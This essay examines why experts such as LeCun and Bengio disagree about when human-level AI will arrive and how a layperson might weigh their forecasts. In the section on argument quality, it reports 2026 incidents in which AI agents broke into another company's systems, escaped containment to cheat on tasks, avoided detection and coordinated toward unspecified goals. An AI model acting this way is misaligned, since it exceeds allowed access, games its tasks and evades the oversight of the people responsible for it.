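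In spring 2026 the panel forecast when AGI would arrive. To count as AGI, an AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, and running it must cost no more than five times as much as human labor. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such an AI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050.

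The date of 2050 therefore assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by 80 percent gives a rough overall probability.

| By | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

On these figures, the overall chance of human-level AI reaches 50 percent only in the late 2050s. In August 2023 Bengio was 90 percent confident that it would arrive between 2028 and 2043, but the panel's figures imply only about a 27 percent chance by 2043. The figures are compatible with what both men have said in 2026, because Bengio says it may take only five years and LeCun rules out only the years before spring 2031.

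The experts also expect AI to have a large impact before it meets this definition. On average, they gave a 70 percent chance that its impact by 2040 will be at least comparable to that of electricity, including an 11 percent chance that it will be comparable to the rise of humans.

The panel's forecasts for software have already proved too cautious. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that take people 3.4 hours, and that it would reach eight-hour tasks around 2030. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours at 80 percent success for Anthropic's Mythos model. GPT-6 Astra has since reached 50 percent success on tasks that take people a work week. If the ratio between the task lengths it can handle at 50 and 80 percent success is the same as GPT-5's, it succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks of about seven hours.

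In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of progress and found a similar pattern. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. This is a good reason to expect AGI somewhat earlier than the panel does. How much earlier depends on whether software tasks measure most of what AI still lacks, which LeCun denies.

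In the next round, which ended on June 10, the panel estimated the risk of AI killing more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's estimates of the chance that this happens by 2100. The estimate is 2 percent if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10 percent if AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. Panelists considered faster progress more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. Even the lower estimate is above the 1 percent that Bengio considers unacceptable.

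### What AI researchers have said

More than half of LEAP's experts are economists or policy specialists. For a 2025 report, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked people in the AI field about LeCun's main technical claim. Of 475 respondents, 76 percent thought that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, got a similar result from a differently worded question. Only 27 percent of 111 respondents agreed that existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI, which Field defined as AI that is better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists.

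So most respondents agreed with LeCun about the technical route, at least before the AI proofs of 2026. But neither question was about timing. Someone who thinks AI needs one more idea, and expects it next year, would also say that scaling alone is unlikely to work. Bengio might have answered the same way in 2023, when he thought deliberate reasoning was missing. It is also unclear what "current approaches" covers, since some respondents may have had in mind only plain text prediction and not the reinforcement learning that produced reasoning models.

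Other surveys cover researchers' attitudes to AI. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in one survey favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In a University College London survey of 4,260 researchers in summer 2024, 54 percent thought AI had more benefits than risks and only 9 percent thought the reverse (Tech Brew, 2025). These views are compatible, because a person can expect AI to do more good than harm and still want it to arrive more slowly. Neither result shows when researchers expect human-level AI.

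The best-known survey to ask AI researchers for dates is from 2023. Its 2,778 respondents had all published at one of six leading conferences or journals. Their combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. A year earlier, a survey of 738 researchers had put that date at 2060. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. The earlier survey covered only two of the six venues, but this probably doesn't explain the change, since researchers from the four added venues answered similarly to those from the original two.

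*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, leaves open whether the change reflects real learning or an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years in the future. The 2023 forecast of 2047 and the LEAP panel's 2026 forecast of 2050 were both 24 years away when they were made, which fits such a habit. This may be a coincidence, since the two groups and definitions differ. The 2022 forecast of 2060 does not fit, because it was 38 years away.

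### How wording and selection change the result

The 2022 and 2023 surveys asked some respondents about occupations instead of tasks. The table shows when the combined forecasts reached 50 percent.

| Machines can do | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 2164 | 2116 |

An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but in the 2023 survey it was 69 years later, 2116 instead of 2047. Respondents may think of translating a page when they read "task", and of a nurse's whole night shift when they read "occupation". Someone arguing for Bengio could quote the earlier date, and someone arguing for LeCun could quote the later one from the same survey.

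The form of the question also affects the answers. The researchers asked half the respondents for the year in which the probability would reach a given level, such as 50 percent, and the other half for the probability by a given year. The two forms are logically equivalent, but the second tends to produce later dates.

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that parts of the 2023 survey told respondents to assume that machines would eventually outperform people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. Another researcher, Tim van Erven, took part in the survey and later regretted it.

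A subtler problem with LEAP was that the Forecasting Research Institute at first reported predicted shares of the panel as probabilities. It had asked panelists what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. A panelist who is certain that 2030 will be a borderline case, with 30 percent of the panel choosing "rapid", should answer 30 percent, although she sees no chance that most of the panel will choose it. Readers noted in comments on *Introducing LEAP* that the Institute corrected its wording after critics pointed this out.

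Most people who receive these surveys don't answer them, which can skew the results. About 15 percent answered in 2023, and Field heard from 10 percent of the 1,090 people he emailed. Suppose 30 percent of all researchers expect human-level AI soon, and 20 percent of that group reply, compared with 10 percent of everyone else. Out of 1,000 researchers, 60 who expect it soon and 70 who don't would reply, so the survey would put the share who expect it soon at 46 percent instead of 30. If skeptics were more likely to reply, the survey would understate that share.

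The bias can be much larger when people volunteer. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in its open survey for 2025 gave a median date of 2030 for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task. The project is known for a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years, so it probably attracts people who find that plausible. But people outside its following also have short timelines. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, Mariami Tkeshelashvili says that most respondents expect AGI-like systems within a very few years.

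Journalists then select from the experts again. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported in November that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. This claim is consistent with every survey described here, because "may" is accurate even if the chance is 2 percent.

### Pioneers and company staff

Hinton sides with Bengio and was one of the 22 researchers behind September's warning about an intelligence explosion. *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"* (정, 2026) also lists Dawn Song among them, a vice president for AI research at Meta, LeCun's former employer. Gary Marcus shares LeCun's doubts about language models.

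Michael I. Jordan is more skeptical than LeCun, who expects machines to match people eventually. Jordan told Cerf that he considers superintelligence science fiction and that no step in Hinton's argument for it is credible. As Jordan describes that argument, scientists have worked out how the brain learns and can reproduce it in silicon. They can then make as many copies as they like and combine what the copies learn, which leads to exponential growth and superintelligence.

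He is right to doubt the first step, because nobody understands the brain well enough to reproduce it. But the argument doesn't need that step, since language models prove theorems without closely reproducing a brain. Developers already routinely combine what copies of a large model learn during training, so the doubtful step is the last one, from shared learning to runaway growth. Jordan didn't give Cerf an argument about that step or a date.

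Jordan also criticized the people who give the warnings, describing them as young company staff who are naive, do no real engineering and enjoy grand ideas. That may be true of some, but it doesn't fit the best-known signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies. They include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines. The statement describes "a real risk" that AI will advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. Another signatory, Shengjia Zhao, added that the leading labs will soon have AI that is more intelligent than the most capable humans by nearly any measure.

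These employees chose to sign, so their number is weak evidence of what their colleagues think, and the statement gives no date. Jordan suspects that the companies' calls for regulation are "theater" meant to protect them from criticism. That motive could explain why executives speak up, but it doesn't show that their forecasts are wrong.

Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned to summarize the evidence, so it has to cover the range of scientific opinion and not only his. The 2026 edition treats three paths to 2030 as plausible: progress could slow down, continue at its present rate, or speed up sharply if AI begins to accelerate AI research. Opinions also vary widely on whether people could lose control of AI. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says the report found present systems incapable of causing this, and that AI would first have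 to get much better at hiding its actions, resisting shutdown and planning on its own over long periods. LeCun also considers planning a major weakness of current AI, so he and Bengio could both accept this judgment of today's systems while disagreeing about how long it will remain true.

### What lies behind the disagreement

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether a long discussion would bring experts' views closer together, as it should if they disagreed mainly because they had not heard each other's arguments. Of the 22 participants, half were AI experts worried about extinction or a similar catastrophe, and half were skeptics, mostly superforecasters. For about two months, they read background material, questioned each other and looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds.

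The two groups hardly converged. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 percent, and the skeptics' was 0.12 percent. One of the best questions they found was whether independent testers would conclude by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the roughly 20-point gap by only about one percentage point on average.

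The two groups were much closer when asked about a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years. The skeptics' median was 30 percent and the worried group's was 40 percent, so part of the dispute was about how soon AI could do such damage. The groups also started from different views of the world. The skeptics thought that drastic change is usually slow and wanted strong evidence before expecting an exception, while the worried group thought it natural that much smarter machines would displace people.

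LeCun and Bengio differ in a similar way. LeCun relies on the fact that AI has proved harder than expected for 70 years, while Bengio relies on recent trends and the absence of any known barrier. They have argued in public since 2019, so another debate is unlikely to bring them to agreement. But the Institute's project was about catastrophe by 2100, and a dispute about timing should be easier to settle, because Bengio's 2023 forecast will have failed if human-level AI has not arrived by 2043.

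Field examined whether experts disagree because some are unfamiliar with the arguments. In his survey, 63 percent of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and the least worried respondents knew the least about such ideas. He found two clusters of belief. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool, thought the risks were overstated and believed people could always switch off a misbehaving AI. Others saw it as an agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself.

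The averages in the table, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), show how much the answers varied by profession.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

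Very few safety researchers answered, probably only seven, since all nine of their averages are whole numbers divided by seven. Most came from a single fellowship program. The link between knowledge and worry could also go in either direction, because people who are already worried are more likely to read about AI safety.

Unfamiliarity doesn't explain LeCun's position. He argued about instrumental convergence at length with Stuart Russell in 2019 and rejected the conclusion because he expects designers to build in safeguards. Field's two clusters describe the disagreement better, though LeCun doesn't fit fully into either. He wants to build machines that plan and pursue objectives, which makes them agents, but he thinks their designers can keep them as controllable as tools.

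Experts can also agree on the measurements and draw different conclusions. Because people disagreed about what measurements of AI's research ability implied, METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to ask 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters what would follow from various hypothetical test results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later were about equally accurate about progress in 2025. They disagreed more about whether better test scores would lead to wider changes. LeCun and Bengio can likewise both accept METR's time horizons and still disagree, because LeCun doubts that success on tasks a program can grade is much evidence about the rest of intelligence.

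A large part of the uncertainty is not disagreement at all. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* attributes about half of the variation in forecasts to differences between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. Statisticians add the two as squares:

total spread² = spread between experts² + spread within each expert's forecast²

If both spreads are 10 years, the total spread is about 14 years. If every expert agreed on the same central date, the total would fall only to 10 years. By this calculation, most of the uncertainty about when human-level AI will arrive would remain even if LeCun and Bengio agreed on a date.

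## How a non-specialist can judge which expert to trust

Someone who can't check the mathematics of neural networks still has to decide how much to believe LeCun and how much to believe Bengio. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, examined this situation in general: two experts contradict each other, and a layperson has no opinions of his own on the subject that he can rely on. Goldman thought the layperson can sometimes find good reasons to trust one expert more than the other. He listed five places to look:

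- the experts' arguments and how they answer each other
- how many other experts agree with each side
- what people qualified to judge experts think of them, including their credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

Goldman also defined "expert" more strictly than most people do. By his definition, an expert has many true beliefs about a field's main questions and can work out correct answers to new ones. In a looser sense, an expert may know only the evidence and how other researchers interpret it. LeCun and Bengio are clearly experts on neural networks in the strict sense. But if they really disagree about when human-level AI will come, at most one of them is largely right, so at least one is an expert on that question only in the looser sense.

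### Laypeople and equals

The two men face a different problem from the layperson's, because each has learned that someone with about the same ability and evidence disagrees with him. Philosophers call such people epistemic peers and have argued for two decades about how they should respond to disagreement. In David Christensen's example, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out an even split of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 each and the other gets $45. Christensen thinks each friend should now consider the two answers about equally likely. Adam Elga defends the same rule, which he calls the "equal weight view". Thomas Kelly objects that it ignores who reasoned better. If the correct share is $43, the friend who got that answer made no mistake and needn't lose as much confidence as the other.

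Elga accepts that his rule gives little guidance in messier disputes. Two people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related questions, so each has grounds to consider the other a poor judge of the whole subject rather than a peer. LeCun and Bengio could say the same of each other, since they also disagree about language models and about how easily designers can make AI safe.

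A layperson has no opinions on those related questions and can't tell who read the evidence correctly. He can only decide how much weight each man deserves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that LeCun put the chance of human-level AI by 2031 at 5 percent and Bengio put it at 50 percent. If *w* is the share of the layperson's trust that goes to Bengio, then

probability = *w* × 50% + (1 − *w*) × 5%

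Trusting LeCun and Bengio equally gives an estimate of 27.5 percent. Giving Bengio 30 percent of the trust lowers it to 18.5 percent, and giving him 70 percent raises it to 36.5 percent. So a layperson who trusts one man more than twice as much as the other still ends up with an estimate well away from both of theirs.

### How well each man argues

Laypeople can check some arguments themselves. Anyone with a calculator can confirm the arithmetic in LeCun's argument about accumulating errors and see that it assumes the errors are independent. When laypeople can't follow an argument, Goldman suggests they watch how the debate goes. If one speaker keeps answering objections and the other doesn't, the first probably knows more.

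By this test Bengio does somewhat better. His 2024 post went through the objections he had met, one by one. LeCun conceded in 2024 that treating errors as independent was "a very strong assumption", but a paper he co-wrote in 2026 repeats the claim that errors grow exponentially. He also cut his estimate of how much a child sees by a factor of ten without changing his conclusion. But Bengio has used the same range of 5 to 20 years for several different events, which makes it hard to know what to object to.

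They also describe the AI incidents of 2026 differently. In July, agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. LeCun told Forlini that such agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" in badly built test environments. Bengio wrote that agents in that year's incidents had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, tried to avoid detection and worked together toward goals "nobody had specified". A layperson can check whether anyone told the agents to attack another company, since that is an ordinary question of fact. Both men may be partly right, if staff set the task and the agents chose to do it by breaking in. The comparison is a little unfair to LeCun, because he was chatting in a café, while Bengio was writing and could link to investigations of the incidents.

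LeCun is more inclined to attack people's motives. On the social network Threads, he was asked about Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who warns about AI while building it. LeCun said Amodei was "intellectually dishonest and/or morally corrupt", or else had a "huge superiority complex", according to The Decoder. A layperson can see that LeCun left out another possibility. Amodei may believe that powerful AI is coming anyway and that careful people should build it, which is the reason Anthropic gives for its existence. LeCun's insults don't rebut any argument, though he may still be right about language models.

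Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies may reflect only practice at debating. LeCun's side gained three points with the audience in Toronto, which is at best weak evidence about who knew more. A deeper difficulty is that a layperson may need some of the expertise he lacks to tell whether a reply answers an objection. He can notice that Bengio replied to the comparison with Pascal's wager, but he has to think about probabilities to judge whether the reply works.

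### When extra supporters add evidence

It seems natural to count how many experts support each man. Goldman showed that this can mislead, using the rule for updating odds. Suppose expert X accepts a claim, and then expert Y does too. The layperson's new odds that the claim is true are

old odds × P(X accepts | true) / P(X accepts | false) × P(Y accepts | X accepts, true) / P(Y accepts | X accepts, false)

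The last fraction measures how much Y's support adds. If Y is X's devoted follower, he agrees whether X is right or wrong, so the fraction is 1 and his support adds nothing. It also adds nothing if Y agrees with 80 percent of X's true claims and 80 percent of X's false ones.

The table assumes that the layperson starts with even odds and that X accepts 70 percent of true claims and 30 percent of false ones.

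| Second expert | Agrees if the claim is true | Agrees if it is false | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 70% |
| Complete follower | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| Frequent follower | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| Partly independent | 90% | 70% | 75% |
| Fully independent | 70% | 30% | 84% |

Ten fully independent experts would raise the probability above 99.9 percent. One expert with nine complete followers would leave it at 70.

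Open letters are hard to interpret because organizers tend to approach people who are likely to agree, later signers can see the famous names already on the list, and nobody counts those who declined. Bengio has signed several, including a call to ban the development of superintelligence (Riehl, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*). The opinion of the 1,171 company employees who signed July's *Pacing the Frontier* is useful because they have seen models that outsiders haven't. But colleagues who read the same internal results and discuss them with each other have not made 1,171 separate observations. The same caution applies to Mozilla's 2023 statement in favor of open AI development, which LeCun signed.

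Michael I. Jordan told Cerf that young people at AI companies live in a world where talk of superintelligence is commonplace, and compared their gatherings to Parisian cafés in the 1920s. LeCun makes a similar complaint about effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good possible and has long worried about AI. He told Forlini that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy. *Nonprofit LawZero to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (Waters, 2025) reports that Open Philanthropy also helped pay for the launch of Bengio's LawZero. These links are a reason to count the views of some people who worry about AI as one opinion rather than several independent ones, but they don't show that the opinion is wrong.

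Agreement from people who chose to work with either man counts for less than agreement from outsiders. Many of LawZero's researchers have ties to Mila, the Montreal institute Bengio founded, and people who doubted LeCun's ideas would be unlikely to join his company. LeCun, Gary Marcus and Jordan, who now treats AI mainly as an economic and social subject, came to their doubts by fairly different routes. Hinton and Bengio changed their minds at about the same time, after seeing the same systems, so their agreement is less independent. LeCun, who had worked with both of them for decades, didn't change his mind.

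David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, argues that Goldman's principle about followers does not always hold. It can fail when people are good at choosing whom to follow. Patients can't check a surgeon's technique, but if hundreds of them looked at results before choosing the same surgeon, her popularity is evidence of her skill. This is little help with AI timelines, because few forecasts have reached their target dates and followers of LeCun or Bengio therefore had almost no results to look at.

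### Credentials

LeCun and Bengio have both won the Turing Award and the Queen Elizabeth Prize. Bengio is ahead on citations: CBS News calls him the most cited scientist alive and the most cited computer scientist of all time. According to Goldman, a credential means that established experts are satisfied someone has mastered a field's methods and basic facts. Bengio's citations show that researchers found his papers useful, mostly for building neural networks, but they don't measure how well he can predict when future inventions will arrive.

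Some credentials don't show expertise in the field they name. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who found that the expertise of mental health professionals was very doubtful despite their many qualifications. There is no widely respected qualification in forecasting human-level AI, so laypeople need other evidence of expertise.

### Money and institutions

Both men lead organizations that depend on others taking their views seriously. LeCun's AMI Labs raised its money in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Bengio's LawZero announced its funding in September.

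| | AMI Labs | LawZero |
|---|---|---|
| Founder | LeCun | Bengio |
| Type | Company | Nonprofit |
| Premise | Language models are a dead end | Today's leading AI models are becoming dangerous |
| Raised in 2026 | $1.03 billion | Up to CAN$300 million |
| Main sources | Nvidia, Samsung, Bezos Expeditions and others | Canada and Germany |

Investors valued LeCun's company, AMI, at $3.5 billion before adding their own money. If language models reached human-level intelligence in 2029, the company would lose much of its appeal. Constantin (2026), in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*, reported LeCun's prediction that AI labs face a "big bubble explosion" unless they raise prices, and noted that he is "also selling the alternative". LeCun also has an opposing interest, because he joined a fund that invests $1 million to $5 million in young AI companies and may profit from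 AI of any design, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Yann LeCun's second attempt at a VC fund lands with $100M*.

LawZero is a nonprofit, so Bengio can't own shares in it and has less to gain personally. But its budget and influence depend on officials believing that the danger is real and fairly near. Canada and Germany have committed up to CAN$300 million (LawZero, 2026), and they would probably not have committed so much if they thought dangerous AI was 50 years away. LawZero had 15 researchers in 2025, and Hemmadi (2026) reported a campaign to grow to more than 200 staff. LawZero chose to be a nonprofit so that it would be "insulated from market and government pressures", but it will now rely heavily on two governments.

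The money doesn't explain how either man came to his opinion. LeCun published his plan for world models in 2022, while he worked for Meta, and Bengio changed his mind in 2023, two years before founding LawZero. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, has even helped fund both ventures. Sacra's *AMI Labs* lists him among AMI's investors, and his philanthropy Schmidt Sciences was one of LawZero's first donors. Still, an interest can make an opinion harder to give up, because a founder who changed his mind would have to tell hundreds of employees that their work rests on a mistake.

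To show how strongly funding can matter, Goldman cites a comparison of published reports on new cancer drugs that found unfavorable conclusions in 38 percent of those sponsored by nonprofits but only 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. A favorable report is therefore weaker evidence when a drug company sponsored it. The gap doesn't prove that the companies' reports were wrong, since companies may pay for studies of drugs they already expect to do well.

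Suppose an expert with nothing to gain would make a certain claim 80 percent of the time if it were true and 20 percent of the time if it were false. Hearing her make it raises a layperson's probability that it is true from 50 to 80 percent. An expert who profits from the claim might make it 95 percent of the time if it were true and 60 percent of the time if it were false. Hearing it from him raises the probability from 50 to only 61 percent. His statement is still slight evidence for the claim, and his interest is not evidence against it. If he also gives an argument that the listener can check, his interest is irrelevant to that argument.

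By the same reasoning, people deserve more trust when they say something that doesn't suit them. LeCun's exception for mathematics and software is one example, and Bengio's admission that AI lags in robotics is another.

### Whether warnings serve the companies

Capacity quotes LeCun's advice not to listen to chief executives, because they have "a vested interest" in making their products seem powerful. This is a fair reason to discount their predictions about how capable their models will be. A company about to sell shares gains if investors believe its AI will soon do most office work.

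The charge is less convincing when applied to warnings of extinction. LeCun told Forlini that such warnings were "incredibly destructive for everybody", including the industry, and "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". If he is right, executives who give these warnings are hurting their own companies, so greed is a poor explanation for the warnings. He could reply that boasts about AI's power attract investors and that talk of extinction is a side effect.

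Another version of the charge is that large companies could gain from frightening governments into strict rules. If safety testing cost every developer $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in sales would hardly notice, but a start-up might have to close. That motive is possible, but executives with similar products have offered reassurance instead. In 2023 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told WIRED that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving, or arriving fast. An interest in selling AI could lead an executive to give either warnings or reassurance, so it doesn't explain much about which one an executive chooses.

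The charge also doesn't apply to Bengio in this form, because he doesn't sell AI models and wants governments to restrict the companies that do. LeCun, meanwhile, has a reason to tell the public not to believe those companies, since AMI competes with them for money and staff. If readers ruled out every expert with an interest, they would have hardly anyone who understands AI left to consult. The Reuters Institute (2026) uses the term "epistemic nihilism" for the view that no source of knowledge can be trusted.

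### Forecasting as a separate skill

In April 2026, LeCun wrote that Amodei knew "absolutely nothing" about how technological revolutions affect jobs. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Dario Is Wrong*, LeCun told the public not to be alarmed by what Sam Altman, Bengio, Hinton or he himself said on the subject. Business Today's *‘Dario is wrong, knows absolutely nothing...’* (2026) summarizes his view that AI leaders aren't qualified to predict employment.

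He was right to include himself, and the same test applies to timelines. People who build networks are the ones to ask whether a network's summaries will collapse during training. Knowing how the technology works also helps in predicting when researchers will make a new discovery or whether companies can keep tripling their spending, but a historian of technology or an economist may know things about those questions that LeCun and Bengio don't.

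For his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 probability forecasts from 284 people who commented professionally on politics and economics. About 15 percent of the events they called impossible or nearly impossible happened, and more than a quarter of those they called certain or nearly certain did not. Specialists did little better than well-read outsiders, and famous experts tended to do worse than obscure ones. Forecasters who explained everything with one big idea were less accurate than those who combined many small ones and changed their minds easily.

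These results should make laypeople wary of LeCun's "Absolutely no" and of the 95 percent confidence Bengio expressed in 2023, but they don't clearly favor either man. LeCun explains a great deal with one idea, the need for world models. Bengio sounded more like Tetlock's better forecasters when he advised being "really agnostic" in London, but he has also devoted the past few years to one danger.

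Simple rules, such as assuming that a recent trend will continue, made better forecasts than almost all of Tetlock's experts. That supports Bengio's extrapolation of task lengths, at least for the next few years. But LeCun also has a simple rule, that AI has always proved harder than people expected, and Tetlock's research doesn't show which rule to use when two conflict. Tetlock's experts were also forecasting elections, wars and economic growth, not inventions.

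Goldman thought track records might be a layperson's best evidence, because many claims that only experts can assess in advance are easy for anyone to check later. Few people can work out today whether Santa Fe will have a solar eclipse on April 22, 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens. A layperson could therefore recognize an expert by a long record of correct answers, without understanding how the expert reached them. LeCun and Bengio have no such record, because most of their forecasts are not yet due.

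### What would change their minds

Laypeople can judge an expert more easily if he says in advance what would prove him wrong. Tetlock found that experts whose forecasts failed often said they had almost been right or had only got the timing wrong. In a dispute about timing, an expert who gives the second excuse is admitting that he was wrong.

Bengio has the better record of changing his mind in public. His reversal in 2023 can't have been welcome, since it meant that his life's work might do great harm, and he already knew the opposing arguments. This makes it better evidence than a newcomer's opinion, though he could have overreacted to a shock. LeCun has made an exception to his theory for mathematics and software, but he can protect the rest of it by saying that a successful system is no longer a pure language model.

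When an expert is asked what would change his mind, the most useful answer includes an event, a date and a change in probability. To use invented numbers, LeCun might say that if a system built around a language model learned to drive from 20 hours of practice before 2030, he would raise his estimate of the chance of human-level AI by 2035 from 10 to 50 percent. Bengio might say that he would halve his own estimate if AI still couldn't do a week of messy office work by 2030. A journalist interviewing either man could ask him for real numbers.

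### Trust without a consensus

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson is more optimistic than Goldman about what laypeople can do. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2012), she argues that they don't have to assess the science if they can tell whether trustworthy experts agree about it. Laypeople would first check expertise, ranking active and respected researchers in the field above scientists from other fields. They would then check honesty, looking for conflicts of interest, past fraud or a habit of misrepresenting opponents. Finally, they would check whether the experts reason responsibly, which means submitting their work to other specialists, answering criticism instead of repeating refuted claims, and avoiding crackpot theories. If the experts who pass largely agree, Anderson thinks laypeople should accept what they say.

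Anderson's example was global warming, where this approach works well. A person with an internet connection can find out that nearly all climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet, and that many prominent critics work in other fields or have ties to the oil industry.

LeCun and Bengio both rank at the top for expertise, and neither has a record of fraud, though both have conflicts of interest. LeCun has repeated a claim after conceding its main weakness, but this is a small fault compared with those of the people Anderson wanted to exclude. Peer review is little help because the two men mostly discuss timing in interviews, blog posts and debates. Both remain trustworthy experts after these checks, and the wider surveys show no consensus on timing that a layperson could accept.

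A non-specialist can still use the criteria to settle narrower questions on which experts agree, such as whether the systems of early 2026 could cause a loss of control. They can also use them to rule out weak sources, such as an investor with no research experience who promises superintelligence by a specific month.

But even a clear majority can be wrong in an unsettled field. In the early 2000s, most AI researchers had given up on neural networks, and Anderson's advice would have given a layperson good reason to ignore the few who hadn't, including LeCun and Bengio.

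## What to do while the experts disagree

Governments have to decide how strictly to regulate AI before anyone knows whether LeCun or Bengio is right about timing. Someone who gives some weight to both men's views needs a single probability to base a decision on. In the invented example used earlier, a skeptic puts the chance of human-level AI by the end of 2031 at 5 percent, and a worried expert puts it at 50 percent.

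### Combining the forecasts

The plain average, which trusts both equally, is 27.5 percent. Trusting the skeptic three times as much gives about 16 percent.

Another method averages the odds. A probability of 5 percent is odds of 1 to 19, or about 0.053, and 50 percent is odds of 1 to 1. The geometric average of two numbers is the square root of their product, so the combined odds are

√(0.053 × 1) ≈ 0.23

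Odds of 0.23 to 1 are a probability of about 19 percent.

*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows that the plain average is correct when one of two cases applies and nobody knows which. In its example, a claim about "Cambridge" has a 30 percent chance of being true if it refers to the English city and an 80 percent chance if it refers to the one in Massachusetts. If both readings are equally likely, the overall chance is 55 percent. A layperson who thinks either LeCun or Bengio understands intelligence correctly, but can't tell which, is in the same position. The weighted average suits a layperson who has reasons to think one of them is more likely to be right, such as track records or conflicts of interest.

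*Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) recommends geometric averaging when experts interpret the same information differently, which describes LeCun and Bengio fairly well. The paper treats the plain average as a fair compromise between people, but not the best use of the evidence.

The choice of method matters most when one expert is nearly certain. As *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains, geometric averaging takes experts seriously when they give low probabilities. If the skeptic's figure fell from 5 percent to 0.05 percent, the plain average would fall only from 27.5 to 25 percent, but the geometric average would fall from 19 to 2 percent. If he said "never", a probability of zero, the geometric average would be zero whatever the other expert's figure. In 2022 LeCun said "never" about the object on the table and was wrong, so it is risky here to use a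 method that lets one such statement determine the result.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* adds that probabilities obtained by taking the geometric average of experts' odds may not add up to 100 percent. Suppose three experts divide the future into the same three periods for the arrival of human-level AI, with the last including "never". Each gives 50 percent to a different period and 25 percent to each of the others. Averaging their odds this way gives each period about 32.5 percent, for a total of about 97 percent, even though the periods cover every possibility. Commenters replied that averaging odds has done better than averaging probabilities on the forecasting site Metaculus. That is useful evidence, but it comes from questions whose answers are now known.

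Neither a plain nor a weighted average is right if the experts have separate evidence. If both started at 10 percent and each rose to 25 percent after an independent discovery, the two discoveries together would justify 50 percent, more than either expert believes. LeCun and Bengio read many of the same papers, so a layperson shouldn't combine their views this way. A layperson could sensibly start with the plain or weighted average and check whether the other methods would change the decision.

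### Updating after new evidence

The usual rule for updating odds also works for trust: multiply the old ratio by how many times as likely the result was on one view as on the other. Suppose the two experts agree on a test of messy office work that will take place next year. Success has a probability of 0.6 on the worried expert's view and 0.1 on the skeptic's. If an AI succeeds, someone who trusted them equally should now trust the worried expert six times as much, or about 86 to 14. The average rises from 27.5 to about 44 percent:

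0.86 × 50% + 0.14 × 5% ≈ 44%

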